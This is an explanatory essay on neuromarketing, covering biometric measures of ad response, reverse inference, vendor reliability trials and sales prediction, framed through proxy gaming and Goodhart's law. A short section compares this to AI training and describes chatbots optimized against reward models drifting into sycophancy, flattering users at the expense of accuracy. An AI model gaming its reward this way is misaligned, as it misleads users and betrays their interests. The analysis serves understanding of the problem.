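# Optimizing products against biometric responses, and what it shows about proxy gaming by AI

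## Bodily signals as stand-ins for approval

Neuromarketing is the commercial use of brain and body measurements to test or design products and advertising. One simple use is choosing between versions of the same thing. Suppose a firm has ten cuts of a thirty-second advertisement and money to air only one. It shows the cuts to a few dozen volunteers, records how strongly their bodies respond to each, and airs the one with the strongest average response.

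The firm's target, the thing it ultimately wants more of, is sales. It can't count the sales from an advertisement that hasn't aired, so it uses bodily responses as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Optimization pressure is how hard the firm searches for a high proxy score. Choosing among ten cuts applies gentle pressure, while choosing among ten thousand would apply a great deal. Proxy gaming occurs when the winning cut scores well for a reason that has no bearing on sales, or that puts buyers off, so the proxy rises while sales stay the same or fall. The term doesn't imply bad faith, since an editor can game a proxy unknowingly by keeping whatever scored well.

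Some advertisers have received advice that comes close to deliberate proxy gaming. Turner Broadcasting, which then owned CNN, put sensor belts on people who used a phone or tablet while watching television, and found that they looked at the screen less during ad breaks but stayed engaged with the sound. According to MIT Technology Review's *Advertisers Seek Answers from Neuroscience* (2015), Turner then recommended that advertisers consider drawing viewers' eyes back with "sirens, alarms, screams" just before the brand name appears. A siren will probably make viewers look up, but it is much less clear that it will make them buy the product.

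A gentler case is a test by the market-research company Nielsen of a public-service advertisement for the Shelter Pet Project, which encourages people to adopt from shelters. *The Brains Behind Better Ads* (Smith, 2014) gives Nielsen's own account. The advertisement starred a dog called Jules and already scored 6.8 out of 10 on Nielsen's scale. Second-by-second recordings of brain activity and gaze showed that attention and emotion fell whenever Jules left the screen, and that viewers' gaze was split between the dog, the logo and the web address at the end. The team cut the stretches without Jules and cleaned up the ending. In the three months after launch, average monthly traffic to the campaign's website rose from 74,000 to 174,000 visitors.

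Proxy and target may well have risen together in that case. But the traffic figures only compare the months before and after a launch, and no comparison group saw the old cut, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the re-edit and how much from simply running a new advertisement.

### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the brain's blood. Active tissue uses oxygen, nearby vessels respond by supplying more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change. *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes fMRI as an indirect measure of local brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to detect voltage changes from the brain's outer layer. It is very fast but poor at showing where in the brain a change began.

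The other instruments measure responses outside the brain. Skin conductance sensors pass an unnoticeably small voltage across the fingers or palm and measure how well the skin carries it, which depends on the sweat glands. *How to Conduct Valuable Marketing Research With Neurophysiological Tools* (Bigne, Boksem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a response typically arrives one to five seconds after the stimulus. The response reflects how aroused a person is, but not whether the arousal is pleasant. Electrodes on the skin measure heart rate by detecting the heart's electrical activity; a faster pulse tends to go with arousal, and a slowing one with attention. Facial coding software sorts visible facial movements into emotions such as happiness or disgust, but people often watch advertisements with blank faces, which leaves it little to classify.

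Eye trackers usually shine infrared light at the eyes and use the reflections to calculate where a person is looking, fifty or more times a second. People see sharply across only about two degrees of their visual field, so they have to move their gaze to take in detail. Their gaze is therefore a fairly good record of what they inspected.

Of these devices, only the fMRI scanner is confined to the laboratory, and it is also the most expensive, which explains much about which ones the industry uses. Axios' *This is my brain on a puppy ad* (2019) describes an EEG test that its reporter took at Nielsen. The reporter sat in an armchair in a bare, shielded room, wearing a cap with 32 electrodes that took readings 500 times a second, while cameras pointed at the reporter's face. Logos flashed past, then words such as "lovable", then an advertisement for adopting pets, then the logos and words again.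 Without asking the viewer anything, Nielsen's staff looked for a change between the two rounds, on the theory that a successful advertisement would leave the viewer linking "lovable" with the campaign.

Vendors often combine several of these readings into one number. During the 2015 Super Bowl, Innerscope, a Boston company, fitted about 50 paid volunteers with heart and breathing monitors and finger electrodes. It merged the results into an "engagement trace", a line that rose and fell as each advertisement ran. The trace measured physiological arousal, whatever the cause, and MIT Technology Review reported that it peaked in the closing minutes of the game itself.

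### Why companies stopped trusting answers

The older way to test a product or an advertisement is to ask consumers about it. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a survey in which between 70 and 90 percent of market-research clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions, typically with a five-point scale running from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". The answers predict sales, but imperfectly. Someone who intends to replace their car within six months may lose their job, or the new model may ship late, while someone with no such plan may have to buy a car because the old one breaks down.

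People also overstate what they would pay for a product. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they would pay when the offer was binding. The hypothetical figure was on average 21 percent too high, and the gap was wider for expensive products. Researchers can also question people indirectly, by having them choose repeatedly among products that differ in several features and inferring from the choices what each person would pay. This method did about ten percentage points worse than asking directly, although many marketing scholars had expected it to do better.

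Venkatraman and colleagues also object that a survey taken after an advertisement collects a viewer's later reflection on an emotion, which various second thoughts can distort. An instrument that records during the viewing avoids this delay.

All this is a decent argument for looking beyond surveys, but a weaker argument for electrodes than it may seem. If people overstate what they would pay by a fifth, a company that knows this can adjust their answers down, whereas nobody starts with a comparable correction for a sweat response. The failure of indirect questioning is also a warning against assuming that a method gets closer to the truth because it avoids asking outright, though only a warning, since those studies used no bodily measures. The popular claim that around 95 percent of consumer decisions happen subconsciously deserves no weight as support for the industry. Bashar, Elgammal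 and colleagues (2026) make it in *Mapping the consumer mind* without citing a study.

### The industry since 2002

Researchers were measuring bodily responses to advertising decades before the word "neuromarketing" appeared in 2002. In the 1970s they tracked the pupils of people watching advertisements, in the 1980s a group at the University of Wisconsin recorded EEG during television commercials, and in the 1990s two Harvard professors patented "neuroimaging as a marketing tool". Levallois, Smidts and Wouters (2019), in *The emergence of neuromarketing investigated through online public communications (2002–2008)*, found the word's first English use in a June 2002 press release from the BrightHouse Institute, a for-profit company in Atlanta. Smidts himself coined the term independently a few months later. BrightHouse rented fMRI scanners from Emory University's healthcare facilities for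 $550 to $1,000 an hour and charged clients between $50,000 and $250,000 for a study of 12 to 30 people.

The work drew publicity, including a 2003 *Forbes* cover story titled "In Search of the Buy Button". Two months later Commercial Alert, a consumer group, accused Emory of using its scanners "not to heal, but to sell products", and the BrightHouse group eventually shut down. In 2004 neuroscientists at Baylor College of Medicine scanned people as they sipped Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and found that knowing the brand changed both the stated preference and the brain's response. This became the most cited experiment in the early coverage. The same year, a *Nature Neuroscience* editorial titled "Brain scam?" warned companies that scientists still understood the mechanisms of choice too poorly to justify spending large sums on scans. Some practitioners did little to address this criticism. Researchers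 at the University of California, Los Angeles, working with a consulting firm, ranked the 2006 Super Bowl advertisements by scanning five people. A marketing blogger later noted that market data contradicted the ranking.

The business grew anyway, but more quietly. Nielsen bought 30 percent of NeuroFocus, a Californian EEG company, in 2008 and the rest in 2011. Levallois and colleagues report 13 neuromarketing companies in the United States and Europe in 2008, more than 80 worldwide in 2012 and more than 100 in 2016. These counts depend on which companies qualify as neuromarketing, and the same historians observe that practitioners had begun to relabel older techniques, such as eye tracking and skin conductance, as "neuro".

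The field was still commercially small in 2015. A Nielsen executive told MIT Technology Review that year that the field had about 4 percent of the market for pre-testing advertisements, then worth some $750 million a year, or roughly $30 million. The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, had concluded in 2011 that the technology was not yet "bona fide advertising science". Bashar and colleagues reviewed 341 publications from 2008 to 2025 and describe a steep rise in academic interest after 2015, along with a turn toward machine learning that predicts choices from the recordings.

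### From the signal to the person

Even if the test produces a clear winner among the firm's ten cuts, a lot still has to go right before the choice serves the firm, and more before it serves the viewer.

First, the signal has to reflect the mental state that the firm infers from it. Sweaty palms might mean delight, or alarm at a siren. Inferring a mental state from a signal associated with it is called reverse inference, and it fails whenever several states produce the same signal.

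Then the mental state has to lead to a market outcome. Viewers may love the dog and forget whose advertisement it was. Nielsen listed "Emotion can distract" among its lessons from the Shelter Pet Project.

Picking the top scorer out of ten advertisements raises a problem beyond the accuracy of each measurement, because it favors whatever raises scores, including luck and tricks like the siren. A signal can therefore forecast sales quite well across ordinary advertisements and still mislead a firm that looks for the extreme ones.

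The last step is the effect on the person who watches and buys. Every earlier step can succeed and the outcome can still be bad for the buyer, because the firm's target is sales and people can regret what they buy. Psychologists distinguish wanting from liking, and a person can want something strongly but get little pleasure from it, so sales are also only a proxy for what is good for the buyer.

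Three questions therefore need separate evidence: whether a signal predicts an outcome, whether raising the signal improves that outcome, and whether raising it harms people. Evidence on the first question is easily mistaken for evidence on the others. Intentions, for example, are useful predictors of behavior, but Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, stress that such correlations do not show how much behavior will change when someone changes the intention. In pooled experiments that produced medium to large changes in intentions, behavior changed by only 0.36 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect.

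### Goodhart's law

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. He remarked in passing in a 1975 paper that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. *goodharts law or duck shoving* (2025) recounts how the authorities were trying to restrain inflation through the money supply, and commercial banks responded by creating and using financial instruments that the official measure of money did not count, which soon made the measure useless for policy.

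The familiar wording is later, and comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for open scholarship, quotes it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Strathern's "target" is the number people have to hit. In the vocabulary used above, that number is the proxy.)

Two cautions apply when using Goodhart's law to explain advertisements. First, Goodhart's banks were clever and had reasons to dodge the measure, while the volunteers are not trying to dodge anything. In the ten-cut case, the search exposes the weakness without an opponent. Second, the law describes a tendency. Many changes raise both proxy and target, and clearing up a muddled final shot is probably one of them. The practical question is how much pressure a given proxy can take before it stops tracking the target,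 and the answer will differ from one signal to another.

### The same problem in AI training

AI developers also need a stand-in for something they can't measure directly. A company that builds a chatbot wants it to give answers that people would still approve of on reflection, but it can only collect quicker signals, such as which of two answers a person preferred, a thumbs-up, a click, or a return visit the next day. Developers commonly train one model, the reward model, to predict human judgments, then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to raise the predicted score. One known result is sycophancy, where the chatbot tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

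Training a chatbot with a reward model has the same structure as choosing among the ten cuts, but it involves far more searching. An advertising team has to pay to edit each cut and test it on volunteers, so it stops after a handful. A reward model needs very little computation to score another answer, and a training run can go through an enormous number of them, shifting the chatbot each time toward whatever scored higher. No one looks at most of those answers, whereas an editor would notice that the winning cut had a siren in it.

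The comparison is also limited because neuromarketing grew out of distrust of what people say, and most ratings of chatbots are things people say. Evidence that sweat or brain waves are poor guides to approval therefore bears little on whether a thumbs-up is a poor guide too. Evidence about what happens to an imperfect measure under heavy selection should carry over better, since that problem doesn't depend on whether the measure is a bodily signal or a click. The gap in searching power may not last either. Once software can predict how a brain would respond to a video, an advertiser can rank the cuts without volunteers and has no particular reason to limit the comparison to ten.

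## What brain, face and skin measurements can show

A neuromarketing company's clients usually want to know whether viewers were excited, happy or drawn to the brand. The company has to infer this from measurements such as sweat or voltage, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

### Sweat and heartbeat

Skin conductance is the easiest of these measurements to interpret. In *The heart, brain, and body of marketing* (2022), a collaboration between Temple University and the market-research company Ipsos, Baldo, Viswanathan and colleagues showed 93 New Yorkers 20 television advertisements, 49 emotional pictures and 16 intense film clips while recording their skin conductance, heart rate and EEG. After each item, participants rated how aroused they felt and how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was (its valence). Items that people rated as more arousing produced larger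 skin responses. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.38 for the pictures, 0.60 for the clips and 0.81 for the advertisements. Skin conductance had no significant relation to valence for any of the three.

These correlations compare group averages for each item, which suits a company that wants to rank advertisements. Averaging over dozens of people removes a lot of noise, so one person's skin response is a much poorer guide to that person's feelings.

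In the same experiment, people's hearts slowed more for unpleasant pictures and clips than for pleasant ones. The relation was strong for the clips (a correlation of −0.87 between pleasantness and the time between beats) but disappeared for the advertisements. Baldo and colleagues suggest this was because none of the advertisements was really unpleasant. That is plausible, but it leaves heart rate without support as a measure of valence for advertisements. Advertisements that slowed the heart more were also easier to recognize later in the session, which fits the link between a slowing heart and attention. Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures*, go further and say that neither heart rate nor skin conductance can separate positive responses from negative ones.

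Arousal is still worth measuring. *Measuring Neural Arousal for Advertisements and Its Relationship With Advertising Success* used an EEG measure of arousal and found that advertisements that evoke more of it are likely to get noticed more, though people don't necessarily like them.

### Frontal asymmetry

To find out which way a feeling points, many companies turn to a comparison between the two sides of the forehead. EEG picks up a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles a second, the alpha band, which tends to weaken where the underlying brain tissue is more active. If alpha is weaker on the left than on the right, the left side is probably working harder. Baldo and colleagues computed the score as:

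asymmetry = (right alpha − left alpha) ÷ (right alpha + left alpha)

In an influential model by the psychologist Richard Davidson, relatively greater left frontal activity accompanies approach motivation, the inclination to move toward something, and relatively greater right frontal activity accompanies withdrawal. Marketers therefore take greater left activity as a sign that viewers feel drawn to what they see. But the model doesn't equate approach with pleasure. Anger counts as an approach emotion because angry people tend to go after whatever caused it, so an infuriating advertisement could produce greater left activity even if the measurement is accurate.

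Some evidence supports this interpretation. *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation predict population level TV* cites studies in which the left side of the brain was relatively more active when people watched television content or film clips they judged positively, and others that link this asymmetry to the dopamine system. Byrne and colleagues reviewed 174 papers on EEG in marketing and found that the asymmetry was the most consistent sign of preference among measures based on frequency bands, although results were mixed for every measure they looked at.

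Evidence against the asymmetry measure has also been growing. Baldo and colleagues found no relation between asymmetry and either valence or arousal, for any kind of material. They suggest that their unpleasant items may not have made people want to withdraw, which is a reasonable explanation under Davidson's model. That explanation works less well for *An EEG-Guided Olfactory Interface* (2026), which found no difference in asymmetry between several induced emotions, including pleasure and anxiety, which should differ under the model. The paper describes the measure as noisy and "trait-loaded", meaning that it reflects a person's stable disposition more than their current feeling.

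*Generative-augmented multimodal neuroaffective decoding for product evaluation* (2026) points out that the sign and meaning of the asymmetry depend on the reference electrode, how the data are cleaned, the channels and the formula. An analyst with several defensible ways to calculate a score, some of which can flip it from positive to negative, will sometimes find a relation with preference by chance. Journals are also more likely to publish analyses that find one. A tally of published findings, such as the one by Byrne and colleagues, is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

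### Faces

Proponents of facial coding make the boldest claim, that it can identify which emotion a viewer feels. At Sensory Logic, a company that sold the service, trained coders reviewed video of viewers' faces in steps as short as a thirtieth of a second. They sorted muscle movements into 23 "action units" from a system by the psychologist Paul Ekman, then used those to identify seven core emotions. In a description reprinted in *Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011), the company listed universality among the method's strengths and added that even a person born blind shows emotion the same way.

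The method works only if people who feel an emotion usually make the matching face, and people who make the face usually feel the emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists with differing views reviewed the evidence for both in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not nearly often enough to support the method. Adults scowled only about 30 percent of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled when they were not, for example while concentrating. The review also criticized a common kind of older experiment, in which people match photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words, because the list steers them toward the expected answer.

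Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same issue of the journal that testing six stock expressions doesn't test whether faces are informative, because people distinguish dozens of expressions, many of them blends, and also use voice and posture. Cowen, Keltner and other colleagues later used software to analyze about six million online videos from 144 countries, and reported in 2021 that 16 kinds of facial expression occurred in similar situations around the world. Barrett objected that the software had learned from human raters' labels and so measured how people interpret faces, which may differ from what the people in the videos felt.

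Both sides of this dispute would object to a company converting fixed expressions into a handful of emotions. The critics think the conversion is unsound, and the defenders of expression think it uses the wrong categories and leaves out most of the useful information. The method is also poorly suited to advertising, because people watching commercials often look fairly neutral. Academic reviewers whom Stipp and Woodard quote doubted that human coders could catch such slight movements. They preferred a rival that used electrodes over the facial muscles to detect movements too small to see, and reported only whether a reaction was positive or negative.

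### Reverse inference

All of these claims infer a state of mind from a signal, but in most of the experiments behind them, researchers put people in a state of mind and measured how the body responded. Baron, Zaltman and Olson, in *Barriers to advancing the science and practice of marketing* (2017), trace the early belief in a "buy button" partly to people confusing these two directions. People assumed that each thought or feeling produces a unique pattern of brain activity. If that were true, the pattern would be enough to identify the thought or feeling.

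How much can we learn by reasoning backwards? The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data* (2006), worked out an answer with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ [P(signal | state) × P(state) + P(signal | no state) × P(no state)]

Here P(state) is the prior, the probability of the mental state before one sees the signal, and P(state | signal) is the probability afterwards. The most important factor is whether the signal appears more often with the state than without it.

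Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks connect with language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity there. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1 percent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 percent). If a researcher starts with a prior of 0.5 that a task involves language and then sees activity in Broca's area, Bayes' rule puts the probability at 0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5), or about 0.69.

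That is a modest gain for one of the best-known associations in neuroscience. The activity is about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. More than half of the comparisons that activated the spot didn't involve language. The prior of 0.5 is also generous. Researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task wasn't designed to involve the process in question, so the prior should usually be lower, and a prior of 0.2 rises to only 0.36.

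The Bayes factor of 2.3 depends partly on the size of the region Poldrack chose, a cube 20 millimeters wide. With a 4-millimeter cube it rose to 4.5, and with a 40-millimeter cube it fell to 1.7. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, would fill a cube of about 28 millimeters. The database's categories were also crude, with "language" covering everything from speech sounds to grammar. Better categories might make some inferences stronger.

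Poldrack's lecture slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* list claims about voters' brains made ahead of the 2008 American presidential election. One was that pictures of the candidate Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region also includes Broca's area, which is involved in processing grammar, so someone could have claimed on much the same evidence that Thompson made voters think about grammar.

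Poldrack notes that the same arithmetic applies to any observable sign, including behavior. If delight and alarm are equally likely to make palms sweat, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and a sweaty palm should not change a firm's opinion about which one caused it. The firm can still have good reason to think that viewers were delighted, but that reason must come from other evidence, such as laughter.

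One partial remedy is to train a statistical model on recordings from people whose state or choice researchers already know, then test its predictions on new recordings. Bilucaglia, Mainardi and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Machine-learning/deep-learning methods in neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience* because such a model directly estimates the probability of a state given a signal. (One of the paper's six authors works for a neuromarketing company and another co-founded one.) Among the studies they introduce, a model using EEG from 231 people classified willingness to pay for products into two classes with 75 percent accuracy. Models classifying emotions in 22 people from EEG and several other signals were right 44 to 52 percent of the time.

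A measured error rate is a real improvement on a story about what a brain region does, but the prior probability that a product is appealing still matters. If half the products in the training data were appealing and only a tenth of a client's are, the model will predict appeal too often unless someone corrects for the difference. The training labels are also usually ratings or choices, so the model predicts what people would say or do, and any claim about an underlying feeling needs a separate argument.

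### Wanting and liking

Researchers have relied especially heavily on reverse inference when studying the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, is active when people anticipate reward. Poldrack describes one study in which the upper part was active while players of an economic game punished cheats, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another he describes, both parts were more active in mother rats suckling their pups than in rats receiving cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

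The word "rewarding" can describe something we want or something we like, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating the two. He uses "wanting" to mean the urge to get something, which a sight or smell can trigger without any conscious plan. Liking is the pleasure of having it. We tend to want what we like, so the two are hard to tell apart in daily life. Berridge's evidence comes mostly from animals in which experimenters changed one and checked whether the other changed too.

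To do that they needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on how much an animal ate, so they used faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Faces are far more reliable evidence of liking here than in advertisement testing, because the experimenter controls the taste and the reactions are few and stereotyped. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' striatum, the animals stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they went on licking their lips at sugar. Mice with a mutation that leaves them with too much dopamine ran to a sweet reward more eagerly but showed no extra pleasure in it. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat greedily, but their faces showed no more liking for the food and, if anything, more distaste.

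Liking did increase when the researchers injected opioid drugs into certain small areas. One of these, about a cubic millimeter in a rat, lies in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum is therefore involved in both wanting and liking, and a scan that averages over all of it can't cleanly separate the two.

The human evidence is more limited because researchers have to ask people how much they enjoyed something. Some Parkinson's patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsive gambling or shopping, often without reporting a matching increase in enjoyment. That fits Berridge's account, though compulsive behavior in a medicated patient is quite different from ordinary behavior such as choosing a snack.

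A strong response in the ventral striatum could therefore mean that a viewer is drawn to a product that will give little pleasure. It could also reflect surprise, because the region responds more to a reward that is better than expected than to the same reward when it is fully expected. Even a response that did reflect pleasure would not show approval, since a viewer who is trying to lose weight may respond strongly to a burger, enjoy it, and later wish they had never seen the advertisement. The signal could still forecast sales, for which wanting may be the right thing to measure. Stipp and Woodard, writing for the industry, connect the dopamine system with "feelings of wanting".

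### Reliability

A signal is of little use to an advertiser, whatever it means, if responses from a second group of viewers would rank the advertisements differently. Van Diepen, Boksem and Smidts tested whether the rankings from six EEG metrics were consistent across groups in 2024, with 116 people and 13 television commercials. Four metrics measured the strength of the signal in different frequency bands (alpha, beta, theta and gamma), and a fifth was alpha asymmetry.

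The remaining measure was intersubject correlation, which is how closely different viewers' brain signals rise and fall together. As *Higher levels of narrativity lead to similar patterns of posterior EEG activity* (2023) explains, the analyst looks for weighted combinations of electrodes whose signals are as similar as possible across viewers, then measures that similarity. The idea is that viewers respond at the same moments when they are following the same story, and at different moments when their minds wander.

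According to MediaCat's *Study shows which brainwaves are best for ad testing*, intersubject correlation was rated "excellent", alpha and beta strength "good" and alpha asymmetry "poor". Intersubject correlation was also the only metric that could reliably distinguish responses to different versions of the same advertisement, which is what the example of the ten cuts requires. Nagel's *How Reliable Are EEG Metrics in Ad Testing*, written for the industry's trade association, reports that most of the metrics need at least 30 to 40 viewers for stable results. Repeating each advertisement also helps, but people get bored after about three showings.

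The finding on asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the measure's good results in the review by Byrne and colleagues. The review counted how often published studies had connected asymmetry with preference, while Van Diepen and colleagues tested whether the measurement repeats. Random error in a measure limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else, including preference. The maximum correlation is the square root of the measure's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.4 can't correlate above about 0.63, even with an outcome measured without error. Asymmetry may do better with other material or longer recordings. But small studies, flexible analysis and selective publication would also produce a popular measure that fails to repeat.

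Adding viewers solves only part of the problem, because a study also needs enough videos to compare. Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, recorded EEG from 28 people who watched 14 pitches from the television program *Shark Tank*. They cite work suggesting that about 25 people are enough for a reliable intersubject correlation. Fourteen pitches, however, are too few to show much about what makes pitches succeed. By their own calculation, the study had only a 38 percent chance of detecting even a large relation between that correlation and how a pitch fared, and they call the study exploratory.

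Intersubject correlation also doesn't show whether a response is positive or negative. Viewers' brain activity can rise and fall together because a story grips them or because a siren startles them.

### The NeuroStandards trial

The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) reached its skeptical 2011 verdict after a trial, begun in 2010, that compared eight vendors of the technology. Between them, the vendors used fMRI, several kinds of EEG, skin and heart measurements, facial coding and electrodes on facial muscles. Each received the same eight finished commercials, from sponsors including American Express, Campbell Soup and General Motors. Vendors that normally showed commercials within a program also received a sitcom episode. The ARF asked the vendors to recruit people aged 18 to 49 and otherwise to work as they would for a paying client, with their own procedures and sample sizes. Twelve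 academic specialists, including Poldrack, then evaluated the reports, and a senior panel of four questioned the vendors in person in January 2011.

Stipp and Woodard report that academic reviewers had several criticisms of neuromarketing research. Samples were usually below 100 and sometimes as small as 20. Vendors argued that small samples were enough because brains are much alike, but this did not persuade the reviewers. Few studies were proper experiments, such as testing a commercial with and without a particular scene. Many vendors used their own formulas to calculate combined scores, and several vendors refused to disclose details that the reviewers wanted, even under confidentiality agreements. The vendors answered that their conclusions had matched their clients' own measures of success, but the reviewers wanted peer-reviewed evidence and proof that repeating a measurement gives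 the same result.

The trial's leader, three of the four senior panelists and one of the specialists later analyzed the vendors' results in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness* (Varan, Lang and colleagues, 2015). They concluded that there was "no common truth" among the results. The ARF, summarizing the paper, says that the methods produced different results and that the vendors' secrecy made it impossible to find out why.

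One defense of the vendors is that they were measuring different things. Stipp and Woodard report that at the January meeting, most of the apparent disagreements turned out to come from vendors using the same or similar words for different measurements. The companies' own descriptions support this. Innerscope defined "emotional engagement" as attention that triggers an emotional response, and calculated it from how strongly and how synchronously an audience's bodies reacted. Neuro-Insight defined "engagement" as a sense of personal relevance, and derived it from brain recordings. Sensory Logic claimed to capture engagement from faces. Because these measures differ, the three companies should not be expected to rank eight commercials in the same order.

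If the defense is right and the scores measure different things, the vendors didn't contradict one another. But for an advertiser who wants to know which commercial will sell more soup, most of the scores would probably be poor proxies for sales. The trial couldn't show which ones, because it didn't compare the scores with sales. The vendors also tested different people in different places, so some of the disagreement may be sampling error of the kind that Van Diepen and colleagues later measured.

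Richard Silberstein of Neuro-Insight wrote in comments to the ARF that a technique can be scientifically valid and still give a client little that is new or commercially significant. The ARF advised advertisers to use the methods, mainly for ideas early in an advertisement's development, and to check afterwards whether the scores matched market results.

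## How well bodily responses predict sales

After its trial of eight vendors, the ARF started a follow-up project that collected sales records as well as commercials. Six corporate sponsors paid for it. Venkatraman and colleagues published the results in 2015. Their study tested surveys and most of the industry's instruments on the same commercials.

### Surveys and scanners on the same commercials

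The researchers showed 37 thirty-second television commercials to 277 people. Of these, 186 answered survey questions, 29 wore skin, heart and breathing sensors while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, 29 wore EEG nets, and 33 lay in an fMRI scanner. Some of the survey group also did a speeded sorting task, an implicit measure that uses reaction times to estimate how strongly people associate a commercial with pleasant or unpleasant words.

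The outcome was each commercial's advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when advertising increases by 1 percent. Among the commercials with clearly positive estimates, the average was 0.14, so 10 percent more advertising was associated with about 1.4 percent more sales. Five companies supplied enough data to cover 26 of the 37 commercials.

When the researchers tested each set of measures on its own, the surveys were by far the best predictor. They started with a model based only on which company each commercial came from. They then added how much people liked the commercial, how familiar they were with the product, whether they recognized the commercial later and how much it changed their intention to buy. Adding these survey answers improved the model's fit by 72 percent. They then kept the survey answers in the model and added each of the other sets in turn.

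They judged fit by R², the share of the variation between commercials that a model accounts for. Adding any variable tends to raise R², even a useless one, so they used an adjusted version:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − k)

Here n is the number of commercials and k the number of coefficients the model has to estimate.

| Added to the survey answers | Adjusted R² | Change |
|---|---|---|
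| Nothing | 0.537 | |
| fMRI | 0.856 | +59.4% |
| Implicit measures | 0.580 | +8.0% |
| EEG | 0.521 | −3.0% |
| Eye tracking | 0.498 | −7.3% |
| Skin, heart and breathing | 0.378 | −29.6% |

Only the fMRI improvement was statistically significant, and only one of the four brain regions in that model contributed significantly, the ventral striatum.

Sweat and heartbeat measures had almost no effect on the accuracy of the forecasts. Adjusted R² fell by 29.6 percent because its formula penalizes extra variables, and these measures added three. Undoing the adjustment gives an ordinary R² of about 0.80 with or without them. EEG and eye tracking predicted elasticity moderately well when the researchers left out the survey answers, so they probably pick up much of what a survey would have found for less money. The researchers also averaged every signal over the full thirty seconds, which may have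 hidden brief reactions that EEG and skin sensors detect well.

The fMRI result is more fragile than its adjusted R² of 0.856 makes it look. The researchers estimated the model's 19 coefficients from only 26 commercials. The coefficients are a constant, five for differences between companies, nine for the survey answers and four for brain regions. A model with 26 coefficients would normally fit 26 commercials perfectly even if every measurement were random, and this one has only seven fewer. Its R² before adjustment is about 0.96. The adjustment allows for the extra variables on average, but with so few commercials per coefficient, one or two unusual commercials could change the result a lot.

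Some of the coefficients are also hard to believe. Commercials that people recognized better sold less, other things being equal. A rise in purchase intentions went with much greater effectiveness at one consumer products company and lower effectiveness at another, with each estimate based on four commercials. There may be good reasons for these patterns, but a regression with too many variables also tends to produce them.

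The statistical test is borderline as well. The fMRI improvement has a p-value of 0.011, meaning that useless variables would produce an improvement at least this large about 1 percent of the time. But the researchers tested five sets of measures. Multiplying the p-value by five to allow for this gives 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The regression also treats the elasticities as exact, though they are uncertain. Of the 21 with a published margin of error, only 10 differ from zero at the 5 percent level.

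The biggest limitation is that the researchers fitted the model to all 26 commercials and kept none back to test it on. A model can fit its own data closely and still have very little predictive validity, which is how well a measurement forecasts outcomes in cases that weren't used to build the forecast.

Still, Venkatraman and colleagues chose the four brain regions in advance because of their known roles, and earlier work had already linked the ventral striatum to purchases, so the finding is not just a chance result from a long search. Ventral striatum activity had almost no correlation with how much people liked the commercials (−0.03), so it could plausibly add information that the surveys missed.

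### The ventral striatum in other markets

Gregory Berns and Sara Moore scanned 27 adolescents as they listened to fifteen-second clips of songs. Venkatraman and colleagues report that activity in the same region, the ventral striatum, was related to the songs' sales over three years. However, *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reports that this activity correctly classified only 30 percent of the hits.

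*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* reports a study in which 22 people in a scanner looked at photographs of 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's new menu. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated at 0.28 with each dish's sales over a year, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in sales. A model that also used the dishes' price and weight and the participants' behavior and survey answers reached an R² of 0.33. These figures are lower than an R² of 0.856 from 26 commercials, but more believable because they come from 78 dishes.

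### Why early responses might generalize

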